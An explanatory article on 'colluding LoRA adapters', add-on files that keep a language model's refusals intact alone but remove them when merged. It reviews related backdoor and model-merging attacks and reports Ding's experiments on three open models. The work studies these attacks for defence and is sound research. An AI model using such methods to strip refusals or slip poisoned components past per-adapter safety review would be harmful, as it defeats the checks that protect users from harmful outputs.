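# Colluding LoRA adapters: how adapters that are safe alone can together remove a language model's refusals

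## Adapters, merging and refusal

Colluding LoRA adapters are add-on files for a language model that leave its refusals intact when loaded individually but make it answer harmful requests when loaded together. Ding (2026) named this failure in *Colluding LoRA*, a paper from Mercedes-Benz's North American research arm, and demonstrated it on three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The failure matters because people build customised models from parts made by strangers, and checking each part separately may not reveal what the parts do together.

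### What an adapter is

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers set during training. Each matrix W multiplies the list of numbers x that reaches it, and the result, Wx, goes on to the next step. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every matrix, so each customised version is as large as the original.

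LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids the large file. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original matrix W0 as it was and trained a small correction beside it:

W = W0 + (α/r)·B·A

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product B·A therefore has the same shape as W0, so the two can be added entry by entry. The rank, r, limits how varied the correction can be, because B·A responds to at most r independent patterns in its input and changes the output in at most r independent directions. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the other training settings when the rank changes. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

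A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 32, A and B each hold 4096 × 32 = 131,072 numbers, for a total of 262,144, or one sixty-fourth of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix. A hundred customised versions then needed about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

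Ding uses "base model" to mean the safety-trained model before anyone adds an adapter, though elsewhere the term often means a model that has had no safety training. The base model's own weights stay unchanged, so it can work with many different adapters, and a user can swap them easily.

### Merging

A user who wants a model that is good at mathematics and also writes in a certain style can add two adapters at once. Let D1 and D2 stand for the finished corrections, each already multiplied out as (α/r)·B·A. Linear merging is a weighted sum:

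W = W0 + s1·D1 + s2·D2

The user chooses the weights s1 and s2. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, set them to 1 by default. A two-by-two example, with both weights at 1, shows the arithmetic:

```
W0 = [ 1   0 ]    D1 = [ 0.2   0.4 ]    D2 = [ 0.3  -0.3 ]
     [ 0   1 ]         [ 0.1   0.2 ]         [ 0     0   ]

W0 + D1 + D2 = [ 1.5   0.1 ]
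               [ 0.1   1.2 ]
```

In the top left corner, both adapters raise the number, and their changes add up to 0.5. In the top right corner, they change the number in opposite directions, so a change of 0.4 shrinks to 0.1. Tang and colleagues list both effects among the ways a merge can spoil adapters that work well alone. Opposed corrections partly cancel, and nearly identical ones produce a correction about twice as large as either adapter was trained to make. Lower weights shrink every change in proportion. With s1 and s2 at 0.5, the merged matrix has 1.25 and 0.05 in its top row and 0.05 and 1.1 in its bottom row.

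The sum adds the finished corrections, D1 and D2, rather than their factors. Adding B1 to B2 and A1 to A2 before multiplying would introduce the cross terms B1·A2 and B2·A1, which belong to neither adapter. The user can write the sum into the model's weights once or keep the adapters as separate files and add their outputs while the model runs. Both methods give the same result because W0x + D1x + D2x equals (W0 + D1 + D2)x. In both cases, the combination, meaning the set of adapters active at one time, determines what the model does.

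None of this is an unusual use of adapters. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, treat the mixing of several LoRA modules as one of the main branches of research on the technique. Besides the plain sum, four named merging methods come up in work on safety:

- Task arithmetic treats the difference between a fine-tuned model and its starting point as a vector that one can scale, add or subtract.
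- TIES drops the smallest changes, settles on one sign (up or down) for each weight, and averages only the changes that have that sign.
- DARE deletes a random share of the entries in each set of changes and scales up the remainder to compensate.
- KnOTS, a method designed for LoRA, re-expresses the adapters' corrections in a shared set of directions before a method such as TIES merges them.

### How refusal gets into a model, and how it gets lost

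A model trained on a very large body of text also learns from harmful text and can produce more of it. Developers add refusal afterwards. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good replies, which are refusals when the request is harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety training can work with little data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two open models answered none of the harmful requests in a standard test set after extra training on 256 safety examples.

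Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of harmless everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on a hundred deliberately harmful examples raised the share much further, to 80.0 and 91.8 percent respectively, but the Alpaca result was more surprising because a developer would have no reason to expect it.

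Other groups have since found the same effect with LoRA and with narrower data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for two small open models on two harmless datasets, five times each with different random seeds, and harmful compliance rose in every case. The increase was much smaller when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the cause is more the content or format of the new data than the mechanics of fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of refusal in two models after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though smaller than after training on harmful data. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on questions and answers about telecommunications raised its share of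 unsafe replies on one test set from 5 percent or less to 36.7 percent.

Researchers disagree about how much of this safety loss is avoidable. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute most of it to poor training settings. They cut unsafe replies from about 16 percent to about 5 percent, with no loss of usefulness, by adjusting settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. One of their three harmless datasets did almost no damage even before these adjustments. In *DataRx* (2026), a higher learning rate increased the safety loss in all three models tested, but it also improved accuracy on most of the tasks, so a developer who tunes for accuracy has a reason to choose the less safe setting. The model with the weakest initial safety training lost a good deal of safety even at the lower rate.

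The experiments of Guo and colleagues fit both sides of this dispute. Full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, which suggests rather rough training of the kind that Kim and colleagues warn against. With LoRA, the model answered 2.4 percent of the harmful requests after 100 examples, fewer than before training. After 5,000 examples it answered 44.8 percent, but its MMLU score fell only to 65.3. An adapter can therefore weaken refusal badly with little loss on a test of general ability. The effect varies by model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 9.1 percent under the same LoRA training. Both models are mid-sized, and whether the largest models behave the same way is an open question.

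Guo and colleagues explain the fragility by arguing that safety training mainly controls whether a model's representations of harmful content lead to a refusal or an answer. On their account, the weakened model still holds those representations. When they replaced its internal state at the final layer with the safe model's, they restored 96.9 percent of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the state at the final layer almost completely determines the next word anyway. The speed of recovery is stronger evidence. After harmless fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero, and a model that had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests probably couldn't relearn it from so few.

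Some loss of refusal is thus an ordinary side effect of customising a model, even without an attacker. A moderate rise in harmful answers after someone adds one or two adapters does not by itself show that anyone intended it.

### Measuring refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Kim and colleagues write it as

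ASR = (1/K) · [S(f(h1)) + S(f(h2)) + … + S(f(hK))]

where h1 to hK are the harmful requests, f(h) is the model's reply to a request, and S is 1 if a judge marks the reply as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The name is a little misleading, since no attack need take place. The same figure describes an unmodified model that receives plainly worded requests.

A model that declined every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so researchers also report the false refusal rate (FRR), the share of harmless requests that the model declines. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a small set of safety examples made models much safer, but too many made them overly cautious. Ding measures FRR on ordinary Alpaca instructions, once by searching the replies for typical refusal phrases and once with a small classifier trained to recognise refusals. The unmodified Gemma2-2B has an FRR of 2.4 percent by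 the first method and 1.7 percent by the second.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the requests used to measure it. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is a list of bluntly worded harmful instructions that most safety-trained models decline. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, covers a wider range of behaviour, and Ding describes it as more challenging. The same model can have an ASR near zero on AdvBench and well above zero on HarmBench.

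It depends just as much on the judge. The crudest judge is a keyword search that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attack. It mistakes gibberish for harm, and it misses refusals in unusual wording. Most recent work uses a language model as the judge instead. LlamaGuard 3, from the company Meta, labels replies as safe or unsafe under a list of hazard categories. The HarmBench classifier is a separate model, released with the HarmBench requests, that detects harmful replies to them. Ding ran both on the same three unmodified models with the HarmBench requests:

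| Unmodified model | ASR by LlamaGuard 3 | ASR by the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 25.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 26.4% | 5.6% |

For Gemma2-2B, the ASR under LlamaGuard 3 is eight times the ASR under the HarmBench classifier. This is probably because a reply can touch on a hazardous subject without giving the requester what they asked for, and LlamaGuard 3 may flag such replies when the HarmBench classifier does not. The gap almost disappears on AdvBench because these models refuse nearly every request in it. An ASR therefore means very little unless the judge and request set are named, and figures from studies with different judges are not directly comparable. Within one study, the change in ASR between configurations under the same judge is more informative than the ASR itself.

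Harmfulness scores also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small model on the same data with different random seeds, and in the most extreme case the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also varied when its replies included some randomness, as they normally do in use. A difference of a few percentage points between two adapters may therefore be noise, but a jump from near zero to above 90 percent is not.

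In per-adapter review, a reviewer checks each adapter for safety before accepting it, either by running tests of this kind on the base model with only that adapter attached or by scanning the adapter's weights.

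## What counts as collusion between adapters

Reviewing adapters one at a time relies on the assumption that safe adapters combine into a safe model. Colluding adapters violate that assumption. Merged models can also go wrong in several other ways, which papers describe in similar terms, such as poisoned parts and hidden behaviour. The differences matter to defenders because a check that catches one kind of failure can miss another completely.

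### Three conditions

Ding requires that each adapter be safe alone, that the adapters be harmful together, and that the harm not appear outside the intended set. To apply these three conditions, a reviewer takes a suspected set of adapters, C, and measures every attack success rate (ASR) with the same judge and the same list of plainly worded harmful requests.

- Safe alone: with any single adapter from C on the base model, the ASR stays near the base model's own.
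- Unsafe together: with all of C active, the ASR on those same requests is far higher.
- Specific to the set: combinations that lack at least one member of C do not show the rise.

Without the "safe alone" condition, merging one harmful adapter with any other would count as collusion, even though per-adapter review can already catch the harmful one. "Near" has to allow some difference, because benign fine-tuning and the random seed both change the ASR. A sensible standard is the spread that ordinary adapters show on the same base model. The condition also excludes damage that adds up across adapters. Suppose a base model has an ASR of 5 percent, and each of two adapters raises it to 15 percent alone. If the pair together raises it to 25 percent, that isn't collusion, because testing each adapter alone would have revealed its share of the increase.

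Ding also wants each adapter to be useful enough that someone would download it. Usefulness affects how far an attack could spread, but two useless adapters could remove refusals just as thoroughly, so it is better to leave usefulness out of the definition.

The "unsafe together" condition requires the merged model to give harmful answers. An absence of refusals is not enough, because a bad merge can also stop refusals by reducing the model to gibberish. The model must also give these answers to ordinary prompts. This distinguishes collusion from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour switched on by an input trigger, which is a word, phrase or pattern in the prompt. Colluding adapters instead have a combination trigger, which is the presence of the whole set. Once the set is complete, the model is likely to answer anyone's harmful requests. A tester who has merged the right adapters can therefore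 find the problem with a public list of harmful requests such as AdvBench, without having to guess an input trigger as they would for a backdoor.

A test for collusion must use the same requests on each adapter alone and on the merged model. A backdoored adapter looks safe when the tester leaves out its trigger and unsafe when the tester includes it. If someone tested the adapter alone without the trigger and the merged model with the trigger, almost any backdoor would look like collusion.

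The "specific to the set" condition rules out two simpler problems: a merging method that damages refusal whichever adapters are merged, and an adapter that damages refusal in every merge. A reviewer could find either problem by merging each new adapter with one standard partner and testing the result. An adapter that causes harm only with a different partner would pass this test.

The conditions can be written more exactly, with T standing for any combination of adapters:

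```
Safe alone:            ASR(a) ≈ ASR(no adapters)     for each adapter a in C
Unsafe together:       ASR(C) far above ASR(no adapters)
Specific to the set:   ASR(T) ≈ ASR(T without any members of C)
                       for every T that lacks at least one member of C
```

The last line compares T with T without the members of C, so that an unrelated harmful adapter in T does not confuse the result. If T is a single adapter from C, only the base model remains, and the line becomes the "safe alone" condition. That condition is still worth stating separately because a reviewer can check it in full, with one test per adapter, but can only sample specificity. For a set of three adapters, a reviewer can test all three pairs inside the set, but cannot test every outside adapter that might join one or two of its members. Ding's evidence on this point comes from two mismatched pairs, both with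 the same honest partner.

This definition leaves open whether the model stays unsafe when a user adds an unrelated adapter to the complete set, though in practice the harm may well persist. It also takes the merging weights as given, although a set that removes refusal at full strength might not do so at half strength.

### One bad part

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, studied merges in which every part is harmless by itself. In their talk slides, they compare this to "mentos and coke", where two harmless ingredients react, and the more familiar danger to "beer and sewage", where one bad ingredient ruins the mixture. Most published attacks on merging rely on one bad part, so a defender can in principle stop them by checking each part before merging.

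A single harmful fine-tune does not count as collusion, because the adapter is unsafe alone and its effect does not depend on a specific set of adapters. Ding trained one such adapter for comparison. It made refusal fail on ordinary prompts, and Llama3-8B with that adapter alone had an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.5 percent on HarmBench, against 5.6 percent without it.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Someone merges several models for their skills, one of them has poor safety training, and the merged model inherits the fault. Wang and colleagues cite Hammoud and colleagues' *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) for this problem. It isn't collusion, because one of the models was already unsafe before the merge.

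A backdoor is harder to classify because the adapter can look safe in an ordinary test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, put one into a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B. When a user asked about OpenAI, the answer mentioned Amazon 85 percent of the time, compared with never for a clean adapter. The two adapters scored almost the same on a coding test (0.194 and 0.198), so a user who wanted help with code would have had no reason to be suspicious. Such an adapter is safe on ordinary prompts and misbehaves when triggered, whether it is used alone or merged. Merging therefore doesn't cause the change from safe to unsafe that collusion requires.

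The trigger in that experiment was the mention of a well-known company, which any user might type by chance, so a request without strange words can still contain a trigger. "Ordinary" therefore has to mean that the tester chose the requests without knowing of a trigger, and that the behaviour appears across harmful requests in general, not just on one subject.

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the later version of this work, adds merging, but the attacker does it. The attacker merges one backdoored adapter with useful adapters that other people have shared, then uploads each result as a single file. Users download what looks like a better adapter for medicine or programming. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with adapters for commonsense reasoning, the backdoor still fired about 96 percent of the time after the merge, and average accuracy on the tasks fell only from 87.5 to 84.7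 percent. Some of these backdoors removed refusal, so the harm can be the same as in collusion. The attack is structured quite differently, though, because the useful adapters are harmless, the backdoored one is harmful from the start, and the user receives one file that already contains everything. Merging lets the attacker produce many infected adapters with little effort, but it doesn't activate the backdoor.

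In the remaining attacks of this kind, the victim merges the models, and low merging weights and the other models' changes tend to make a backdoor ineffective. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing backdoors succeeded less than 20 percent of the time after a merge, even when they worked well in a single model. Its own attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with one backdoored model among clean ones. The attack could even affect a task that came from another contributor, so that the merged model labeled a speed-limit sign carrying the trigger as a stop sign. The models were image classifiers, which don't refuse requests, and an attack counted as successful when an image with the trigger received the label the attacker wanted.

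In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They merged one backdoored version of Llama-3-8B with two clean ones and measured how often a rare word in the prompt triggered a fixed output. The rate was 100 percent under task arithmetic and between 91.8 and 96.8 percent under three other merging methods. With an ordinary backdoor, the rate fell from 100 percent before merging to zero afterwards. Their own backdoor also had a rate of 100 percent before merging, so merging either left it unchanged or weakened it slightly, whereas in collusion merging strengthens the harmful behavior.

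Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *BADTV*, with a component whose backdoors work whether a user adds it to a model to gain a skill or subtracts it to remove one. They report near-perfect success rates on image and language models. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim will merge wants a component that works in every combination, and the better it does so, the less the attack depends on a specific set of components.

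*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to collusion because its attack needs no secret trigger by default. One contributed model makes the merged model much more vulnerable to several known attacks, including jailbreaking, in which a user words a harmful request to get around refusal. The tests covered more than 170 merged language models and six merging methods. Earlier attacks on merging reached success rates of about 20 percent in these tests, while RogueMerge reached 100 percent for backdoors and 80 percent for jailbreaking.

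Merge Hijacking was one of the earlier attacks that did poorly there, although Yuan and colleagues had reported high success rates for it. Both results may be right, because Yuan and colleagues used text classification tasks and a hidden output of one fixed word. Such an output is much easier to preserve through a merge than a long, harmful free-text answer.

RogueMerge still fails the "safe alone" condition, or at least does not aim to meet it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who tests with jailbreak prompts before deployment would measure the same success rate as the attacker. An input trigger would hide the weakness from that test, but it would also turn the attack into a backdoor. If a version passed every test alone but removed refusal in any merge, only the "specific to the set" condition would exclude it from the definition. Excluding it seems right, since one trial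 merge with any standard partner would expose it.

### Harmless parts with an input trigger

MergeBackdoor, the attack in *From Purity to Peril*, meets the "safe alone" condition in a way that the previous attacks do not. Wang and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, the text model BERT and two language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. Inputs containing the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer no more often than chance before merging, and almost every time afterward. The strongest detectors they tried did not flag the separate models.

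Even a tester who knows the trigger would find each part of MergeBackdoor harmless, and merging the parts creates the danger. MergeBackdoor still falls outside the definition because it needs an input trigger as well as the merge, and the merged model behaves normally until that trigger appears.

MergeBackdoor is excluded here, but it is arguably harder to detect than collusion for a defender who can test merged models. Running AdvBench or HarmBench on the merged model would expose colluding adapters but would probably miss a triggered backdoor. Collusion is worse in another way, because the attacker doesn't need to get a trigger phrase into anyone's prompt, and every user of the merged model can obtain harmful answers, even without knowing about the attack.

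Ding makes the same distinction in a table of four threats, sorted by where the harmful part is and what activates it. A prompt jailbreak is in the prompt, while a fine-tuning attack is in one model or adapter and is always active. A "composite backdoor" is spread across several adapters and activates when the input contains particular words, whereas colluding adapters need only be combined. The table is useful, but Ding's text misleadingly names BadMerging alongside MergeBackdoor as an example of a composite backdoor. BadMerging needs only one backdoored model, and Zhang and colleagues assume that all the others come from honest contributors. Finding and removing that model would end the attack, but MergeBackdoor has no single bad model to find.

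### Parts that are not whole adapters

The definition speaks of adapters, and some related failures involve smaller or larger parts. In Gradient Assembly Poisoning (2026), the parts are the two factors of one adapter, A and B, and the checks look at each factor separately. The adapter's correction is the product B·A, so neither factor does anything without the other. A small example shows how little one of them reveals:

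```
A = [ 2  1 ]

B = [ 1 ]  gives  B·A = [ 2  1 ]        B = [ 0 ]  gives  B·A = [ 0  0 ]
    [ 0 ]               [ 0  0 ]            [ 1 ]               [ 2  1 ]
```

The two corrections share the same A, but one changes only the top row of the weight matrix and the other only the bottom row, so someone who inspected A alone could not tell which change was coming. This resembles collusion because separate checks miss something that exists only in the combination. But a factor has no behaviour of its own to test, so it is "safe alone" only trivially. The problem is also easier to fix, because a reviewer can multiply the factors and check the adapter as a whole. That check fails to catch colluding adapters because each one passes it on its own.

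The three conditions apply unchanged to whole fine-tuned models as well as adapters. For example, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports models that are harmless separately but severely misaligned once merged.

They do not apply when nobody merges anything. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied a user who works with two separate models in turn. The user gives the difficult but innocent part of a job to a strong model with firm refusals, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker, more compliant model. One experiment used 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B-chat together succeeded in 42.7 percent of them. Opus alone never succeeded. Llama alone succeeded in 2.0 percent when asked directly and 3.3 percent when it did both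 parts of the job, which suggests that the gain came from using two models and not merely from splitting the work. GPT-4 judged the programs, and no security expert checked them.

"Safe" has an unusual meaning in this study because it covers inability as well as refusal. Opus was safe because it refused, while Llama was safe mainly because it couldn't write the program. Some of the weaker models weren't very safe by either standard. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded alone in 24.3 percent of the tasks. Most of the weaker models did better with help from a stronger one, so the effect wasn't specific to one pair.

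More importantly, Opus's refusals were still intact at the end. It had received only innocent requests and answered them properly, so it had no fault that a scan of its weights or a list of harmful requests could reveal. Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models individually is not enough, as Ding does for adapters, but the two problems need different defences. Someone who hosts a merged model can test it before release, whereas the developer of a strong model can't control which other models people use alongside it.

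### Whether intent matters

All three conditions concern what a model does, regardless of what anyone intended. Adapters can't make the secret agreement that "colluding" suggests, and only the person who made them could have planned their combined effect. Two adapters from honest developers who had never heard of each other could in principle meet all three conditions.

Part of this is well supported, since harmless training data can weaken refusal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the same effect in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes its own experiments. Two honestly trained adapters might each weaken refusal too little to notice, but together weaken it enough that the model stops refusing. Each would be safe alone and the two unsafe together, but the effect probably wouldn't be specific to that pair, because any other adapter that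 slightly weakened refusal would be just as bad to combine with. Two honestly trained adapters that failed badly only with each other would be a strange coincidence, and none of the cases above is an example.

There are two good reasons to include intent in the definition. First, it affects how a platform should respond, since a malicious uploader should be banned, while an honest uploader's adapter only needs a warning label. Second, it affects what a platform can learn from testing. If bad pairs arise only by accident, a platform can estimate how common they are by testing a random sample of pairs. That estimate would not account for a pair that an attacker designed, particularly if the attacker also recommends using the two adapters together in their documentation, as Ding imagines.

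A reviewer can't measure intent. The same weights produce the same answers whether their maker was malicious or unlucky, and the risk to the user is the same. A rule that required proof of malice would let through pairs of adapters that remove refusals by accident, and would give every attacker a believable excuse.

The survey by Li and colleagues separates backdoors from what it calls safety alignment drift, a loss of safe behaviour that needs no explicit trigger. The distinction is based on whether some feature of the input controls the abnormal behaviour, regardless of motive. Colluding adapters fit this scheme awkwardly because their effect depends on which adapters are combined, not on a feature of the input. They would therefore count as drift, alongside accidental safety loss, even though the choice of adapters acts as a deliberate switch.

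The three conditions should leave out intent, and the word "colluding" should be reserved for adapters that someone designed to meet them. A reviewer who finds a pair that meets all three should block the combination immediately. Establishing who made the adapters, and why, requires evidence from outside the weights, such as whether the same account uploaded both. A strong and highly specific effect would justify looking for that evidence.

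The table compares the cases. "Ordinary prompts" means plainly worded harmful requests, chosen without knowledge of any trigger.

| Case | What activates the harm | Safe alone? | Unsafe together on ordinary prompts? | Specific to the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful adapter | Nothing; it is always on | No | Yes, but it needs no partner | No |
| Badly aligned model merged by accident | Nothing; it is always on | No | It can be | No |
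| Adapter with a backdoor, Liu and colleagues | Input trigger | Only without the trigger | No | No |
| LoRATK, Liu and colleagues | Input trigger | Only without the trigger | No | No |
| BadMerging, Zhang and colleagues | Input trigger | Only without the trigger | No; image classifiers | No |
| Merge Hijacking, Yuan and colleagues | Input trigger | Only without the trigger | No | No |
| BADTV, Hsu and colleagues | Input trigger | Only without the trigger | No | No |
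| RogueMerge in its default form, Zhang and colleagues | Known attack prompts, such as jailbreaks | Not by design | Partly; the aim is weakness to attack prompts | No |
| MergeBackdoor, Wang and colleagues | Merging plus an input trigger | Yes, even with the trigger | No | Unclear |
| Gradient Assembly Poisoning | Multiplying the two factors of one adapter | Only in an empty sense | Does not apply; there is one adapter | Does not apply |
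| Separate models used in turn, Jones and colleagues | A user who divides up the work | For some pairs | No; refusals stay intact | No |
| Honest pair that fails together (hypothetical) | Merging | Yes | Yes | Possible but unlikely |
| Colluding adapters, Ding | Merging | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the few mismatched pairs tested |

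## The Colluding LoRA experiments

The evidence that adapters can meet all three conditions in a language model comes from a single preprint. Ding, its only author, posted it in March 2026 and retitled it in the second version. The experiments used three safety-trained open-weight models, Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, where the number before "B" is the approximate size in billions of weights. For each model, Ding trained a style adapter, which makes the model write in Shakespearean English, and a mathematics adapter. The training aimed to make the model keep refusing with either adapter alone but stop refusing when a user merges the two.

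Ding then compared four configurations of each model: no adapter, the style adapter alone, the mathematics adapter alone, and both. Each configuration received the same harmful requests, as a test for collusion requires. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench in their plain wording, with no input trigger, and LlamaGuard 3 and the HarmBench classifier judged the replies. The attack success rates (ASRs) show whether the adapters meet the "safe alone" and "unsafe together" conditions. A smaller group of merges, in Llama3-8B only, gives evidence on whether the effect is specific to the set of adapters.

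### Refusals with one adapter and with both

| Requests and judge | Models | No adapter | One colluding adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, LlamaGuard 3 | All three | Near 0% | 0.0% | 98.2% to 100% |
| AdvBench, HarmBench classifier | All three | Near 0% | 0.0% | 80.4% to 91.1% |
| HarmBench, HarmBench classifier | Llama3-8B | 5.6% | 0.9% and 1.6% | 60.5% |

On AdvBench, the models gave essentially no harmful answers with either adapter alone, but with both they gave harmful answers to at least four in five requests, even by the stricter judge's scoring. The difference is too large to be chance variation.

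The HarmBench result for Llama3-8B is less extreme but more informative, because the unmodified model already gave some harmful answers. Each adapter alone made the model safer. One lowered the ASR by 4.7 points and the other by 4.0. If these effects simply added, the merged model would have an ASR of

5.6 − 4.7 − 4.0 = −3.1 percent

which is impossible as a rate and in practice means about zero. The measured ASR was 60.5 percent.

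Ding took the harmful requests for training from AdvBench, which also supplied one of the two tests. Requests on the same list are similar in wording and subject, and training had taught the single adapters to refuse such requests and the pair to answer them. The AdvBench test therefore overstates both the safety of the single adapters and the pair's loss of refusal. HarmBench is the fairer test, and the 60.5 percent result there shows that the loss of refusal extends well beyond the list used in training.

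The pair's ASR on HarmBench is still much lower than its ASR on AdvBench by the same judge. HarmBench may simply be harder, or the loss of refusal may partly depend on AdvBench's style of request. Splitting the effect between two adapters doesn't explain the lower figure, because the openly harmful adapter that Ding trained for comparison reached only 52.5 percent on the same HarmBench test. The comparison doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right, since either would lower the HarmBench score of any adapter trained on AdvBench requests, alone or in a pair.

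The two judges also give different estimates of how harmful the pair is. On AdvBench, their figures differ by 7 to 20 percentage points depending on the model, a much wider gap than for the unmodified models. On HarmBench, LlamaGuard 3 is a poor measure of a single adapter's effect because it flags about a quarter of Llama3-8B's replies even without an adapter.

Ding prints some of the replies, with the dangerous parts blacked out. Asked for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, the unmodified model declines and explains what it can't provide. With either adapter alone, the model gives a short stock apology, which it also gives to several quite different requests. With both adapters, it agrees and then gives a numbered list. The visible advice is banal, such as keeping a safe distance from the pursuing car and using the mirrors. Another reply contains a short program for sending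 unwanted messages, similar to what any programming tutorial might include.

A few samples can't establish how dangerous the replies are in general, and the blacked-out parts may be worse. The samples do illustrate that the ASR counts harmful replies whether or not they would help someone who already had a search engine. The models are small, and removing their refusals doesn't give them knowledge they lack. The experiments show that the pair of adapters makes a model willing to help with harmful requests, but they provide much less evidence of how much it can help.

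### Whether the model still works

Ding also checks that the merged model still produces sensible text and that a single adapter does not make the model refuse everything.

The false refusal rate (FRR) barely changes in any of the configurations. This matters most for the single adapters, each of which lowers the ASR below that of the unmodified model, because it shows that they do not make the model refuse ordinary instructions more or less at random. However, almost none of the Alpaca instructions sound dangerous. A model could therefore have a low FRR on Alpaca even if it had become too cautious about harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The uniform apologies are a reason to test for this.

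For general ability Ding used MMLU and perplexity on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives probabilities p1 to pN to the N pieces that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · [log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN] )

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely options each time.

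| Model and measure | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU | 57.57 | 57.47 | 58.79 | 56.78 |
| Gemma2-2B, perplexity | 11.67 | 11.75 | 11.55 | 11.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 73.42 | 74.23 | 72.82 | 74.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 6.79 | 6.64 | 6.74 | 6.63 |
| Llama3-8B, MMLU | 67.76 | 67.76 | 67.90 | 67.40 |
| Llama3-8B, perplexity | 7.57 | 7.16 | 7.37 | 7.10 |

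No MMLU score changes by more than 1.3 points, and the pair of adapters raises the score in one model and lowers it slightly in the other two. The rough full fine-tuning that Guo and colleagues tried lowered a similar model's score by more than 13 points. A user who merged Ding's two adapters and tried the model on everyday tasks would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The adapters also perform roughly as described. Ding tested this on Llama3-8B by measuring perplexity on two specialised datasets, one of instructions with answers in Shakespearean English and the other GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

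| Llama3-8B | Perplexity on Shakespearean text | Perplexity on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 15.91 | 3.49 |
| Style adapter | 5.64 | 3.19 |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.69 | 2.03 |
| Both | 5.86 | 2.26 |

The merged model keeps about 98 percent of the style adapter's improvement in perplexity and 84 percent of the mathematics adapter's. Predicting worked solutions more accurately doesn't necessarily mean solving more problems, and these figures don't include the share of problems the model got right. In one printed example, the model explains how to make a sandwich in mock-Elizabethan with the style adapter alone, but in plain modern English with both adapters. One reply doesn't show how the merged model usually writes, but low perplexity on Shakespearean text doesn't guarantee that users will get replies in that style.

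The measurements support the claim that the adapters look worth downloading, at least to someone who relies on standard scores. Ding does not claim that they compete with the best legitimate adapters.

### Merges with an unrelated adapter

Ding tested whether the harm is specific to the pair by training a non-colluding adapter for programming and merging it with each colluding adapter separately. All the figures below are for Llama3-8B, using HarmBench requests and the HarmBench classifier.

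| Adapters in Llama3-8B | ASR | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 7.57 |
| Coding | 16.0% | 7.28 |
| Coding and style | 16.4% | 7.05 |
| Coding and mathematics | 4.3% | 7.17 |
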